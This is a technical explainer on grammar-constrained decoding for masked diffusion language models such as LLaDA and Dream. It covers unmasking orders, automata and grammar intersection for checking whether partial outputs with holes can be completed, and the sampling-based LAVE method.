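# Grammar-constrained decoding for masked diffusion language models

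## How masked diffusion models fill in text, and why left-to-right grammar checks fail on it

Grammar-constrained decoding restricts a language model, as it writes, to text that a formal grammar allows. Programmers use it when another program has to read the output, because a missing bracket can make a whole data file unusable. Masked diffusion language models, which are fairly new, start from a row of blanks, called masks, and replace them with tokens (words or pieces of words) over several steps, in any order. Most other language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right, and the established methods of grammar-constrained decoding depend on that order.

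Masked diffusion models could benefit from grammar constraints. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, had the 7-billion-parameter model Dream write C++ functions without constraints, 23.8% of its outputs contained syntax errors. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, built Dream by further training an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 580 billion tokens. The other standard test model is LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.

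Both are small by the standards of 2026. Open masked diffusion models now range from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reported a speed of over 1,000 tokens a second for Inception's newest commercial diffusion model, though the makers of closed models do not fully disclose how those models work. Google's open DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and refines blocks of 256 tokens at once. Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, calls its method discrete diffusion, a family that includes models that start from random tokens as well as models that start from masks. Research on grammar has stayed with the older, smaller models. The main experiments used LLaDA, Dream and close relatives with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their error rates may not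 carry over to a model ten times the size.

### Filling a row of masks

The training method explains most of what these models can do. For each training text, LLaDA's training procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Because the rate varies over the whole range, the network learns to fill in anything from a single blank to a text that is entirely blank. It can also use the text on both sides of a blank, whereas an autoregressive model uses only the text before it.

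To generate an answer, the user first fixes its length, say 256 tokens, and the decoder places that many masks after the prompt. It then repeats one operation, the denoising step:

1. The network reads the prompt and the row in a single forward pass. For every masked position it returns a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which in LLaDA's case has 126,464 tokens.
2. The decoder picks a candidate token for each masked position, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution.
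3. A rule scores the positions. The decoder keeps the candidates at the best-scoring positions and turns the others back into masks.

The next step starts from the updated sequence, so its predictions can use the tokens already filled in. Decoding ends when no masks remain.

In this loop, the decoder does not change a token once it has kept it. LLaDA's algorithm assigns such tokens a confidence of 1, which protects them from removal. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, point out that errors persist for this reason, and a misplaced bracket from the third step will still be there at the end. The network also computes the distribution for each position separately, so tokens chosen in the same step may not fit together.

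LLaDA and Dream use different scoring rules to choose which positions to fill. According to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026), LLaDA fills the positions where the top token has the highest probability, and Dream fills those with the lowest entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. The rules often agree, but not always. Suppose one position has two candidate tokens, at 60% and 40%, while another has a top token at 62% and the remaining 38% spread evenly over 38 tokens. LLaDA's rule fills the second position first because its top token has a higher probability. Dream's rule fills the first position first because its entropy is about 0.67, against 2.05 for the second (in natural-logarithm units). A third common rule picks the position with the largest margin between the top two tokens, which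 here is also the second.

The order in which a model fills positions has a large effect on its answers. In *Where-to-Unmask*, Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on several tasks, then varied only the order, filling one position per step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, LLaDA solved 20.0% in random order, 50.5% from left to right and 60.0% by highest probability. An order computed using the correct answers raised this to 84.5%. On the harder MATH problems, however, Dream did worse by highest probability (23.0%) than from left to right (33.5%). A grammar check that dictates the order can therefore make answers more or less accurate, apart from its effect on syntax.

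In practice, the confidence rules stay closer to left-to-right writing than they have to. Kim and colleagues found that Python programs that several models wrote under such rules had syntax trees similar to those of programs the same models wrote strictly from left to right. Programs written in random order resembled the left-to-right ones much less. Their explanation is that a model can assign a high total probability to a token but split it over several positions, as when a final `return False` could go on any of several lines. No single position then scores well, so the decoder fills in the next obvious token instead. Still, placing even one token to the right of a mask leaves a hole, which is a run of one or more masks between fixed pieces of text.

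### Steps, lengths and blocks

The number of denoising steps is configurable and determines how many tokens the decoder must fill at once. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, generated 256 tokens in 32 steps, or 8 tokens per step. Zhang and colleagues used 128 steps for the same length, or 2 tokens per step. An autoregressive model would need 256 forward passes. Diffusion saves less computation than these counts suggest, because LLaDA as released cannot use the cache that lets an autoregressive model reuse earlier computations.

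Fewer steps generally mean worse text, although how much worse depends on the task. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Ye and colleagues found Dream both faster and more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B with 5 to 20 steps. Code seems to suffer more. LLaDA's unconstrained C++ satisfied the grammar in 13.3% of cases in the 32-step experiments of Mündler and colleagues, and in 74.2% of cases in the 128-step experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Each team wrote its own C++ grammar and the second also decoded in blocks, so the step count can't explain the whole difference, but a decoder that commits 8 tokens at a time has more chances to commit tokens that clash than one that commits fewer.

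The fixed length is less restrictive than it sounds. In fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues padded short answers with end-of-text markers, and the model learned to fill leftover positions with them. LLaDA's score on GSM8K hardly changed when they varied the length, at 75.3% for 256 tokens, 73.8% for 512 and 75.3% for 1,024. But the fixed length does affect a grammar check, because the decoder cannot insert extra tokens. A gap of three masks will end up holding exactly three tokens, a constraint that left-to-right decoding does not have.

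Because of the padding, the fine-tuned model is often very confident about end-of-text markers, so a rule that fills the most confident positions first produces far too many of them. With that rule alone, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K was 12.9%, against 72.0% when the decoder chose positions at random. Nie and colleagues fixed this with block-wise decoding, which they call semi-autoregressive remasking. The decoder divides the row into blocks and completes them from left to right, filling positions in any order within the current block. With blocks of 32 tokens, accuracy rose to 73.8%. The base model, whose training involved no such padding, scored about the same with blocks (64.4%) as without (64.7%).

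Blocks of 32 positions have since become a common setting, and both Zhang and colleagues and Sakurai and colleagues use them. They also make grammar checking easier. Everything to the left of the current block is finished text and everything to the right is still blank, so any blank with text after it must be within the block's 32 positions.

### Automata and grammars

A formal language is a set of strings, such as all valid phone numbers or all syntactically valid C++ programs. Methods for keeping output grammatical differ in which languages they can handle, and two classes of languages matter here.

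Regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads symbols one by one. Its definition has five parts: a set of states, an alphabet, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. Dang and Ermon use a small example, the pattern `a(b|c)*de*`, which means one `a`, any number of `b`s and `c`s, one `d`, and any number of `e`s. Three states are enough:

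| State | Symbols it allows | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | `a` leads to 1 | no |
| 1 | `b` or `c` stays in 1; `d` leads to 2 | no |
| 2 | `e` stays in 2 | yes |

The automaton accepts the string `abcbd`, which ends in state 2. The string `abc` ends in state 1, so it is not in the language, but adding a `d` would complete it. The automaton has no valid path for `ae`, so it rejects every string that starts with `ae`. This automaton is deterministic (a DFA) because, from any given state, each symbol leads to at most one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton (an NFA), a symbol may lead to several next states, but for every NFA there is a DFA that accepts the same strings.

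Finite automata cannot match brackets to unlimited depth. If an automaton with ten states reads eleven opening brackets, it must be in the same state after two different counts, say four and seven. It then processes any further input identically in both cases. If it accepts four closing brackets after four opening ones, it will also accept four after seven, even though three brackets are still open.

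Context-free grammars remove the limit. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules, and nested brackets need only two: `S → ( S )` and `S →` nothing. Applying the first rule to `S` gives `( S )`, applying it again gives `( ( S ) )`, and applying the second rule gives `( ( ) )`. Each use of the first rule adds one opening and one closing bracket, so the brackets balance at any depth.

JSON lists and objects can be nested to any depth, as can parentheses, braces and blocks of code in C++. Mündler and colleagues give this as the reason a method restricted to regular languages cannot fully cover either language. In practice, the restriction sometimes matters little, because a form with a known set of fields nests only to a known depth, so a finite automaton can describe it. Dang and Ermon apply automata to JSON function calls.

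Even a context-free grammar captures only syntax. It can require that every brace closes, but the usual grammar for a programming language does not check that a variable exists before the program uses it.

### How the check works from left to right

Constrained decoding for an autoregressive model depends on one test, which Alpay and Senturk (2026) formalize in *Attention Meets Reachability*. The text so far, a prefix *u*, is completable if some continuation *v* makes *uv* a member of the language. Before the model writes each token, the decoder finds every token that would keep the prefix completable, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It allows the end-of-text marker only when *u* itself belongs to the language. A completable prefix therefore stays completable after each step, and any output that reaches the end marker is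 grammatical.

A parser supplies the list of permitted tokens. For a context-free grammar, the parser can be a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that records which structures are still open. After it reads `{"age": 3`, for example, the stack holds an open brace. Another digit, a comma or a closing brace may come next, but a closing square bracket may not, because no list is open. The grammar works with lexemes, such as numbers and keywords, but a model's token may be part of a lexeme or span several, so a practical system has to translate between the two.

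Several widely used tools work on this principle. Outlines compiles regular expressions into finite automata, while XGrammar and Guidance handle context-free grammars.

The test checks only whether a completion exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Alpay and Senturk show the effect with a language of just two strings, `a` and `ba`. Their hypothetical model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. After `a` it stops with probability 10%, and after `b` it continues with `a` only 1% of the time. Both first letters are allowed, so the constrained decoder leaves their probabilities unchanged and outputs `ba` 40% of the time. If the model wrote freely and we kept only the valid outputs, `ba` would make up about 6% of them. Constrained decoding therefore guarantees valid text but can favour text that the model would rarely have finished on its own.

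### A gap in the middle

All of this requires an unbroken prefix. The parser's knowledge of what may come next is the result of having read every symbol before it. Now suppose a masked diffusion model is writing a small C function and has reached this partial output, where each underscore stands for one mask:

`int _() { _ 2; }`

A person can see at once that this partly masked text can become `int main() { return 2; }`. A left-to-right parser reads `int` and stops at the first mask, so it has no state for checking the brackets, the `2` or the closing brace.

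The obvious workarounds all fail. If the parser stops at the first mask, it doesn't check anything to the right. If it skips the masks, it reads `int () { 2; }` and rejects a valid partial output. If it waits until the hole is full, the decoder may already have fixed surrounding tokens that no filling can reconcile, and it cannot change them. Trying every possible filling gives the right answer, but with LLaDA's vocabulary the two masks above already allow about 16 billion combinations, and each further mask multiplies that number by 126,464.

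Before 2025, researchers had extended constrained decoding only to filling a single gap between a fixed beginning and a fixed end, which is what an editor needs to complete code at the cursor. A masked diffusion model can leave many gaps, and their boundaries change at every step.

What has to replace the left-to-right test is a more general one, to apply each time the model proposes a token: can these holes still be filled? In their slides for the ICLR conference, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, put it as "Is there a completion that is syntactically valid?" For the function above the answer is yes. Other fragments are less clear-cut, and Zhang and colleagues discuss one that comes down to this:

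`for ( _ )`

The header of a `for` loop in C needs two semicolons. If the hole between the parentheses in `for ( )` can hold any number of tokens, the model can fill it with `;;`. If it must hold exactly one, the model can complete the header only if its vocabulary includes `;;` as a single token.

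## Deciding exactly whether the holes can be filled: intersecting the grammar with all possible completions

The hole in `for ( _ )` has room for exactly one token, but Mündler and colleagues let every hole hold any amount of text, regardless of how many masks it has. Under this assumption, a program can decide exactly whether a partial output is completable, for any context-free grammar and any number of holes. Their intersection method compares the set of all texts that the partial output could still become with the set of all texts that the grammar allows. If the two sets share a string, the decoder can continue.

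A simpler alternative is to let the model finish, run a compiler on the result and send any error messages back to the model. In their slides, Mündler and colleagues object that this gives no control during decoding and takes an unpredictable number of rounds. Checking each token as the model proposes it avoids both problems. They also stress that their method needs no precomputation, whereas some left-to-right tools must process the grammar and the vocabulary in advance.

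### The constrained infilling problem

Let □ stand for a hole that may hold any text, including none. A partial output is then a sequence of fixed pieces with holes between them:

x = x₁ □ x₂ □ … □ xₙ

The constrained infilling problem asks whether there are strings y₁, …, yₙ₋₁ such that the combined text

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … yₙ₋₁ xₙ

belongs to the target language L.

To convert a row of tokens and masks to this form, the decoder joins neighbouring fixed tokens into one piece and turns each run of masks into one hole. The row `a _ _ b c _` becomes `a □ bc □`, with an empty piece at the end. The run of two masks and the single mask both become □, so the conversion loses the number of masks.

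Left-to-right decoding and code completion at an editor's cursor are older, special cases of this problem. The first has the form `u □`, with a single hole at the end, and the second has the form `p □ s`.

During decoding, the check works as a filter on the model's proposals:

1. The decoder picks a masked position and a candidate token for it, using the model's own scoring rule.
2. It inserts the token and checks whether the new partial output is completable.
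3. If it is, the decoder keeps the token. If not, the decoder sets the token's probability at that position to zero and picks again.

At any one position, redrawing in this way gives each permitted token the same probability as the left-to-right method, which removes all forbidden tokens at once. The decoder tests only the tokens it draws, so it needs just one test if the first one is valid, whereas listing all permitted tokens would require checking every token in the vocabulary.

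Proposals only add text, which is why Mündler and colleagues call the task additive infilling in their conference abstract. The guarantee of left-to-right decoding therefore still holds, so if the row is completable at the start, the finished text belongs to L.

When the decoder keeps several tokens from one forward pass, they may conflict, so it tests them one at a time, each together with the tokens it has just accepted. For example, if it has already placed a closing square bracket that no curly brace can follow, it rejects the brace even though the network proposed both in the same pass. These checks run sequentially, although the model computes its predictions in parallel. *EPIC* (Jin and Han, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown in existing methods to this kind of sequential checking.

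In one recorded case, Dream had to summarise a financial review as JSON, and the schema (a description of the required fields and their types) called for numbers. Without constraints, the model wrote `"capitalGains": "5210.5000"`, where the quotation marks make the value a string. With the constraint, the decoder rejected every attempt to place a string there, because no filling of the remaining holes could have made the output valid. The model then wrote `5210.5000` without quotation marks, which was the correct answer.

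### One automaton for all fillings

A partial output with a hole has infinitely many possible fillings, so a program can't list them, but it can describe them with a small finite automaton. For each fixed piece, the automaton has a chain of states that reads exactly that piece. Between two chains, a state that loops to itself on every symbol represents the hole. For `int □() { □ 2; }`, the automaton reads `int`, then anything, then `() {`, then anything, then `2; }`, and accepts if the text ends there.

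This automaton is nondeterministic, because a `2` after the second hole might be the fixed `2` or might still be part of the filling. The program converts it into a deterministic automaton. In the worst case, this increases the number of states exponentially, but Mündler and colleagues find that automata of this shape usually keep about the same number.

The set C of all fillings is therefore a regular language. The intersection of a context-free language with a regular language is always context-free, and its grammar can be constructed mechanically (Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir, 1961). A program can then check in polynomial time whether that grammar produces any string. This gives the decoder an exact test for infilling: it accepts a token if and only if the intersection of L and C is not empty.

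The approach would fail if the set of fillings were context-free but not regular. The intersection of two context-free languages need not be context-free, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it is empty.

### Building the intersection grammar

A grammar's rules rewrite placeholder symbols, called nonterminals, such as the `S` in the bracket grammar. The intersection grammar has a new nonterminal ⟨p, A, q⟩ for every original nonterminal A and every pair of automaton states p and q. ⟨p, A, q⟩ stands for all strings that A can produce and that take the automaton from p to q.

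The new rules come from the old ones in four ways. Here σ is a single symbol and ε is the empty string.

| Original rule | New rule | Added for |
|---|---|---|
| A → σ | ⟨p, A, q⟩ → σ | all p and q where reading σ in state p leads to q |
| A → ε | ⟨p, A, p⟩ → ε | every state p |
| A → B C | ⟨p, A, r⟩ → ⟨p, B, q⟩ ⟨q, C, r⟩ | all p, q and r |
| A → B | ⟨p, A, q⟩ → ⟨p, B, q⟩ | all p and q |

The rule A → B C joins a string from B to a string from C. If B's string takes the automaton from p to q and C's string takes it from q to r, the combined string takes it from p to r. Any state could be q, so the construction adds a rule for each one. Finally, a new start symbol leads to ⟨q₀, S, f⟩ for the automaton's start state q₀ and each accepting state f.

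Mündler and colleagues prove the construction correct by induction on the number of rules in a derivation. They show that ⟨p, A, q⟩ produces exactly the strings that A can produce and that lead from p to q. Applying this result to the start symbol shows that the new grammar produces exactly the valid texts that match the fixed pieces.

The drawback is the size of the intersection grammar. If the original grammar has |V| nonterminals, |P| rules and |Σ| symbols, and the automaton has |Q| states, the intersection grammar has O(|V||Q|²) nonterminals and O(|P||Q|³ + |P||Q|²|Σ|) rules, where O(…) means that the number grows at most in proportion to the expression. The cubic term comes from the meeting points. With 500 rules of the form A → B C and an automaton of 200 states, which is plausible for a nearly finished function, that term alone gives 4 billion rules. The decoder would need a new intersection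 grammar for every token the model proposes.

### Matched brackets by hand

In a small example, the grammar for matched brackets is `S → S S`, `S → ( S )` and `S → ε`, and the partial output is `( □ ) ) )`. The hole must supply two more opening brackets than closing ones.

The deterministic automaton for this partial output has five live states. The filling may itself contain closing brackets, so the automaton can't detect where the hole ends. Its states therefore record how many closing brackets in a row it has just read.

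| State | What the automaton has read | After `(` | After `)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing | 1 | dead |
| 1 | text ending in `(` | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | text ending in exactly one `)` | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | text ending in exactly two `)` | 1 | 4 |
| 4 (accepting) | text ending in three or more `)` | 1 | 4 |

A closing bracket at the start leads to a dead state, from which state 4 is unreachable, so the construction can ignore it.

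The rule `S → ( S )` must be split because it has three symbols on the right, and the four rule types allow at most two nonterminals there. Splitting it gives `S → L M`, `M → S R`, `L → (` and `R → )`, where `M` stands for everything in a bracket pair after the opening bracket. The rules `S → S S` and `S → ε` can stay as they are.

To find out whether the intersection is empty, the program marks nonterminals that can certainly produce a string. It starts with those that produce a single symbol or the empty string. For example, it marks ⟨0, L, 1⟩ and ⟨1, L, 1⟩, because an opening bracket leads from state 0 or state 1 to state 1. It also marks ⟨1, R, 2⟩, ⟨2, R, 3⟩ and ⟨3, R, 4⟩ for the closing brackets. Then it repeatedly looks for rules whose right-hand side consists entirely of marked nonterminals, and marks their left-hand side. The goal is ⟨0, S, 4⟩, a balanced string that takes the automaton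 from its start to its accepting state. One route there takes seven steps:

| Step | Newly marked | Built from | String so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨1, S, 1⟩ | `S → ε` | (empty) |
| 2 | ⟨1, M, 2⟩ | ⟨1, S, 1⟩ ⟨1, R, 2⟩ | `)` |
| 3 | ⟨1, S, 2⟩ | ⟨1, L, 1⟩ ⟨1, M, 2⟩ | `()` |
| 4 | ⟨1, M, 3⟩ | ⟨1, S, 2⟩ ⟨2, R, 3⟩ | `())` |
| 5 | ⟨1, S, 3⟩ | ⟨1, L, 1⟩ ⟨1, M, 3⟩ | `(())` |
| 6 | ⟨1, M, 4⟩ | ⟨1, S, 3⟩ ⟨3, R, 4⟩ | `(()))` |
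| 7 | ⟨0, S, 4⟩ | ⟨0, L, 1⟩ ⟨1, M, 4⟩ | `((()))` |

The intersection is not empty, so the partial output can be completed. The derivation also supplies a filling. In `((()))`, the first bracket and the last three are fixed, which leaves `((` for the hole. Other fillings also work, such as `)(((`, which gives `()((()))`, but one is enough for the decoder to accept the token.

For the partial output `) □`, the automaton has two live states. A closing bracket leads from state 0 to state 1, which accepts and loops on both brackets. The goal is ⟨0, S, 1⟩. A non-empty balanced string has to start with an opening bracket, which would require some ⟨0, L, q⟩, but from state 0 an opening bracket leads only to the dead state. With the rule `S → S S`, the first S could only be the empty string, which stays in state 0, so the second S would still have to get from state 0 to state 1. The search marks seven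 nonterminals before no more rules apply, and ⟨0, S, 1⟩ is not among them, so the decoder rejects the token.

The same kind of error came up in the experiments with SMILES, a text notation for molecules that puts side branches in parentheses. Without constraints, the model Dream-Coder closed more parentheses than it had opened. With the check, the decoder rejected the extra parenthesis and the model ended the molecule there.

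### Keeping the search small

Even the toy example has a fairly large intersection grammar. Combining each of the four nonterminals with every ordered pair of the five live states gives 100 new nonterminals. The three rules with two nonterminals on the right (`S → S S`, `S → L M` and `M → S R`) give 125 new rules each, and the remaining rules add 14 more. But only 37 of the 100 nonterminals can produce any string, and the derivation above uses only a few of those. Mündler and colleagues use this kind of sparseness to make the method practical.

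Textbook versions of the construction require the grammar to be in Chomsky normal form, which allows only rules of the types A → B C and A → σ. Conversion to that form can square the number of rules, because new rules have to make up for each one removed. Removing `S → ε` from the bracket grammar, for example, would require an extra rule `M → )` for a pair with nothing inside. Mündler and colleagues also allow rules of the types A → ε and A → B, so the number of rules grows only linearly. Before the conversion, they shrink the grammar by merging nonterminals that occur in only one rule and by factoring out pairs and beginnings that several rules share.

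The marking procedure saves much more. It works from the bottom up, starting with single symbols, so it spends no time on nonterminals that can't produce anything. It also stops as soon as it marks the start symbol. Its running time is linear in the size of the intersection grammar. Mündler and colleagues credit the algorithm to an answer on Computer Science Stack Exchange.

The search produces the rules of the intersection grammar only when it needs them, so the program never writes out the whole grammar. This is possible because each new rule is a copy of an original rule with states attached. Suppose the search has just marked ⟨1, M, 2⟩. M appears on the right-hand side of only one original rule, `S → L M`. States 1 and 2 are already fixed, so the search only has to try each possible value of p and mark ⟨p, S, 2⟩ if it has already marked ⟨p, L, 1⟩.

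In the conference version, Mündler and colleagues report that the search skips between 98% and 99.99% of the rules in the intersection grammar. The cubic growth remains in the worst case, and the search can't stop early when the answer is a rejection, because it must mark everything it can before concluding that the intersection is empty. Each check also starts from scratch, although one new token changes the automaton only slightly. In the preprint, Mündler and colleagues list reusing earlier results as future work.

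### Older work on incomplete text

The underlying theory is much older than language models. In ordinary parsing, which has no holes, the automaton accepts only one string. The intersection is non-empty exactly when that string is grammatical, and the marked nonterminals describe its parse. Replacing the single string with a larger regular language extends the procedure to text with gaps. Bernard Lang published a parser for sentences with unknown parts in 1988. Mündler and colleagues also cite Nederhof and Satta, who intersected weighted grammars with automata to parse natural language and likewise filtered out nonterminals that generate no strings.

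The closest earlier work in code generation handles a single hole. *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models* (Melcer, Fulton and colleagues, 2024) constrains an autoregressive model as it completes Python code at a cursor, with fixed text on both sides. The method relies on the right quotient of a language L by the text β after the cursor, which is the set of all strings that become members of L when β follows them. The decoder can then generate left to right in this new language. It checks whether the text before the cursor, together with the tokens generated so far, can still be extended to a member of the quotient, and it lets the model stop only when that combined text is already a member.

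To compute the quotient, Melcer and colleagues adapted the Earley algorithm, a standard parser for context-free grammars. The algorithm normally keeps one table of partial parses for each position in the text, but their version keeps one for each state of an automaton and follows the automaton's arrows instead of moving on to the next character. They note that, with an arbitrary automaton, the algorithm determines whether the grammar and the regular language have a string in common. This check, which is central to the intersection method, was thus available in 2024. Mündler and colleagues applied it to any number of holes, filled in any order, and added a search fast enough to run after each proposed token.

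Melcer and colleagues also explain why the check should work on text and not on a syntax tree with an empty slot. In Python, `{a: □}` looks like a dictionary with one missing value, but the filling `b for a, b in c` makes it a dictionary comprehension. A checker that had already parsed the braces as a dictionary with fixed entries would wrongly exclude this filling. The intersection method works on strings, so it allows both constructions.

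The older system, by Melcer and colleagues, handles several features of Python that no context-free grammar can describe. The intersection method covers only context-free languages, although its developers expect that a suitable preprocessing step could handle simple features of this kind.

### Lexemes that continue across a hole

The examples so far used single characters as the grammar's symbols, but a C++ grammar uses lexemes, whose boundaries may not match those of the model's tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) handles this mismatch in left-to-right decoding, where only the last lexeme can be unfinished. In a partial output with several holes, there can be an unfinished lexeme on either side of each hole.

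A lexer, the program that divides text into lexemes, usually takes the longest match it can find, so it splits `1234 hello12` into a number and an identifier. Next to a hole, the longest match isn't known yet. In `□123`, the digits could be a number or the end of an identifier such as `a123`.

Mündler and colleagues use the partial output `123 □ 789` as their main example (the spaces here only set off the hole). It has three readings:

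- If the filling is `456`, the whole text is one number, 123456789.
- If the filling is a plus sign, the text contains two numbers, 123 and 789.
- If the filling is a plus sign followed by `x`, the text is a number and an identifier, `x789`.

The check must consider all of these, because the partial output is completable if any one of them fits the grammar. It must also rule out combinations that only look possible. For example, `whi` begins the keyword `while` and `ile` ends it, but no filling of `whi □ ile` gives `while`, because both fragments include its only `i`. The same fragments can still belong to one identifier, such as `whi_file`. The program therefore stores the exact characters on both sides of the hole and tests them against the regular expression that defines the lexeme.

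Trying the readings one by one would soon become too expensive. If a partial output had ten fixed pieces with two readings each, there would be 1,024 combinations, each with its own search. Mündler and colleagues put all the readings into a single automaton instead. For `123 □ 789`, it needs three states:

| From | Reads | To |
|---|---|---|
| start | a number | hole |
| hole | anything | hole |
| hole | a number or an identifier | end |
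| start | a number | end |

The last row skips the hole, which handles the case where all the digits form one number. With this automaton, a single search covers all three readings.

Overlapping lexemes cause a similar multiplication. In the SMILES grammar, a `5` can be an ordinary digit or a special lexeme for numbers from 1 to 15. The program detects that every string matching one lexeme also matches the other, removes the overlap and adjusts the grammar. Spaces need separate treatment because lexers normally discard them, which would make `int main` look the same as `intmain`. Invisible markers at the start and end of each word preserve the difference.

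With these additions, Mündler and colleagues prove in the conference version that the check never accepts an invalid text or rejects a token that a valid text could contain. The proof assumes the language follows the longest-match rule, which real languages sometimes break. Melcer and colleagues give the Python expression `0or 1` as an example. A reader might split it into `0`, `or` and `1`, but Python's lexer takes `0o` as the start of an octal number and reports an error.

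The check is also only as strict as the grammar. For their C++ experiments, Mündler and colleagues had to ban multi-line comments inside function bodies. Otherwise, the model could write any broken code between two holes, and the check would correctly count the output as completable because the holes could be filled with `/*` and `*/`. Their C++ grammar also leaves out classes and template functions, so the check would reject some valid programs that use them.

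### A filling taken from the grammar

Sometimes the model keeps proposing tokens that the check rejects, even when the partial output can be completed. This is usually because a hole has too few masks left for what the grammar requires. After 100 rejections, the decoder stops using the model and fills the remaining holes from the grammar.

It can do this with almost no extra computation, because the last successful search has already found a valid text. The program only has to record which rule led to each mark. Following these rules down from the start symbol gives a parse tree, and the symbols at the ends of its branches, read from left to right, form the text. In the bracket example, the program would find `((` this way. For a language with lexemes, a symbol in the tree may stand for a general category, such as an identifier. The conference version then samples characters that fit both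 the lexeme and the fixed text around the hole.

The limit of 100 proposals is meant to be generous. According to the preprint, only 0.7% of valid completions were outside the model's first 50 proposals, so a decoder that stops after 100 misses very few tokens that the model would have proposed later.

Much of the method's syntactic validity comes from the fallback. When Dream-Coder wrote C++, 19.0% of its outputs were valid with the check alone and 99.2% with the fallback. But the model's probabilities don't influence the text that the fallback inserts. In the earlier example, `int □() { □ 2; }`, the model would probably have written `int main() { return 2; }`. A grammar for C also allows `int q() { 2; }`, where the first hole holds an arbitrary name and the second is empty. That function computes and returns nothing.

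## Finding one valid filling by sampling: lookahead and verification

Zhang and colleagues' method, LAVE (lookahead-then-verify), takes text that the model would probably generate and checks whether it is valid, whereas the fallback in the intersection method produces valid text that the model might never have generated. Ordinary decoding discards the model's predictions for masked positions that it does not fill in the current step, but LAVE uses them.

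LAVE relies on the fact that a single valid filling proves that a partial output can be completed. The model's own predictions are a sensible source of candidates, and sampling from them takes almost no extra compute because the forward pass has already been run. If a parser accepts the filled-in text, the filling is the proof, which Zhang and colleagues call a constructive witness.

Sampling also avoids most of the intersection method's complexity. A sampled filling leaves no holes, so an ordinary left-to-right parser can check the result.

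### Testing a proposed token

Let y be the row after the decoder has inserted a proposed token. LAVE looks only at the text up to the rightmost filled position:

r(y) = max { i : yᵢ is not a mask }

Everything after r(y) is blank, and a parser's usual prefix test already allows for text that is still to come. The only difficulty is the masks to the left of r(y). If there are m of them, the decoder should keep the token exactly when some sequence of m tokens fills them and gives a prefix that the grammar can extend to a full text. There are far too many sequences to check them all, so LAVE checks a few likely ones:

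1. The model proposes a token for a masked position, using its own scoring rule.
2. The decoder cuts the row off after the rightmost filled position.
3. It draws N different fillings for the masks in this prefix, with N = 10 in the main experiments. It draws the token for each mask separately, so a filling z has probability P(z) = P₁(z₁) × P₂(z₂) × … × Pₘ(zₘ).
4. An Earley parser tests whether the grammar can extend each of the N filled-in prefixes. These tests can run in parallel.
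5. If at least one prefix passes, the decoder keeps the proposed token and stores that prefix in a cache. If none passes, it rejects the token and the model proposes another.

In the earlier example, `int _() { _ 2; }`, suppose the model has just proposed the closing brace and two masks remain. One sample might fill them with `main` and `=`, which gives `int main() { = 2; }` and fails. Another might use `main` and `return`, which passes, so the decoder keeps the brace. It discards `main` and `return` because they only showed that a valid filling exists, and the model can still choose other tokens for those positions in a later step.

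The test fills each mask to the left of r(y) with exactly one token, so it accounts for the number of masks in the holes. In `for ( _ )`, for instance, the closing parenthesis passes only if one of the samples contains `;;` as a single token. The test does not count the masks after r(y). Like most work on left-to-right decoding, Zhang and colleagues ignore the maximum length when they define a completable output, so an output that passes can still have too few masks left at the end to complete it.

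### Recovering from repeated rejections

Sometimes the model proposes one unacceptable token after another. After τ = 5 consecutive rejections, LAVE replaces everything up to the rightmost filled position with the cached prefix, the last one that passed the test. In the example above, the decoder would insert `int main() { return 2; }`, filling both masks at once. The next forward pass then starts from a different context, so the model may propose a better token.

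If the prefix has no masks left, pasting it in changes nothing, so the decoder takes a single step of left-to-right constrained decoding. It draws a token that the parser allows for position r(y) + 1. The decoder takes the same step if the first five proposals all fail, because the cache is then still empty. Afterwards the model goes back to filling positions in any order.

The pasted tokens come from the model's own distributions, unlike the text that the intersection method takes from the grammar, but they may still be poor choices. The decoder drew each one independently and stored the prefix because it parses, even if it was not the most probable of the ten. It cannot revise those tokens later.

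With these settings, the decoder runs at most 50 parses before recovery begins. An Earley parser can need cubic time on an arbitrary context-free grammar, so for a prefix of ℓ tokens these parses take O(τNℓ³) time in the worst case. For deterministic grammars, where a parser never has to follow several readings at once, the bound can fall to O(τNℓ). At 200 tokens, ℓ³ is 8 million, so the kind of grammar can in principle matter far more than the choice of N or τ.

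### How often ten samples are enough

LAVE is practical only if a handful of samples usually contains a valid filling when one exists. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the C++ version of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with reference solutions. For each problem, they cut the reference solution off at a random point and masked each token before that point with probability 20%, so the original tokens were always a valid filling. They then drew N different fillings from the model's predictions in a single forward pass. With ten fillings, the parser accepted at least one in 98.1% of cases for Dream and 97.3% for LLaDA.

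The study rightly measures rejections of completable texts, the only mistake the test can make. But the texts were parts of correct programs, so each mask had reliable context on both sides. During decoding, the fixed tokens come from the model's own unfinished output, which may be clumsy or contradictory but still completable.

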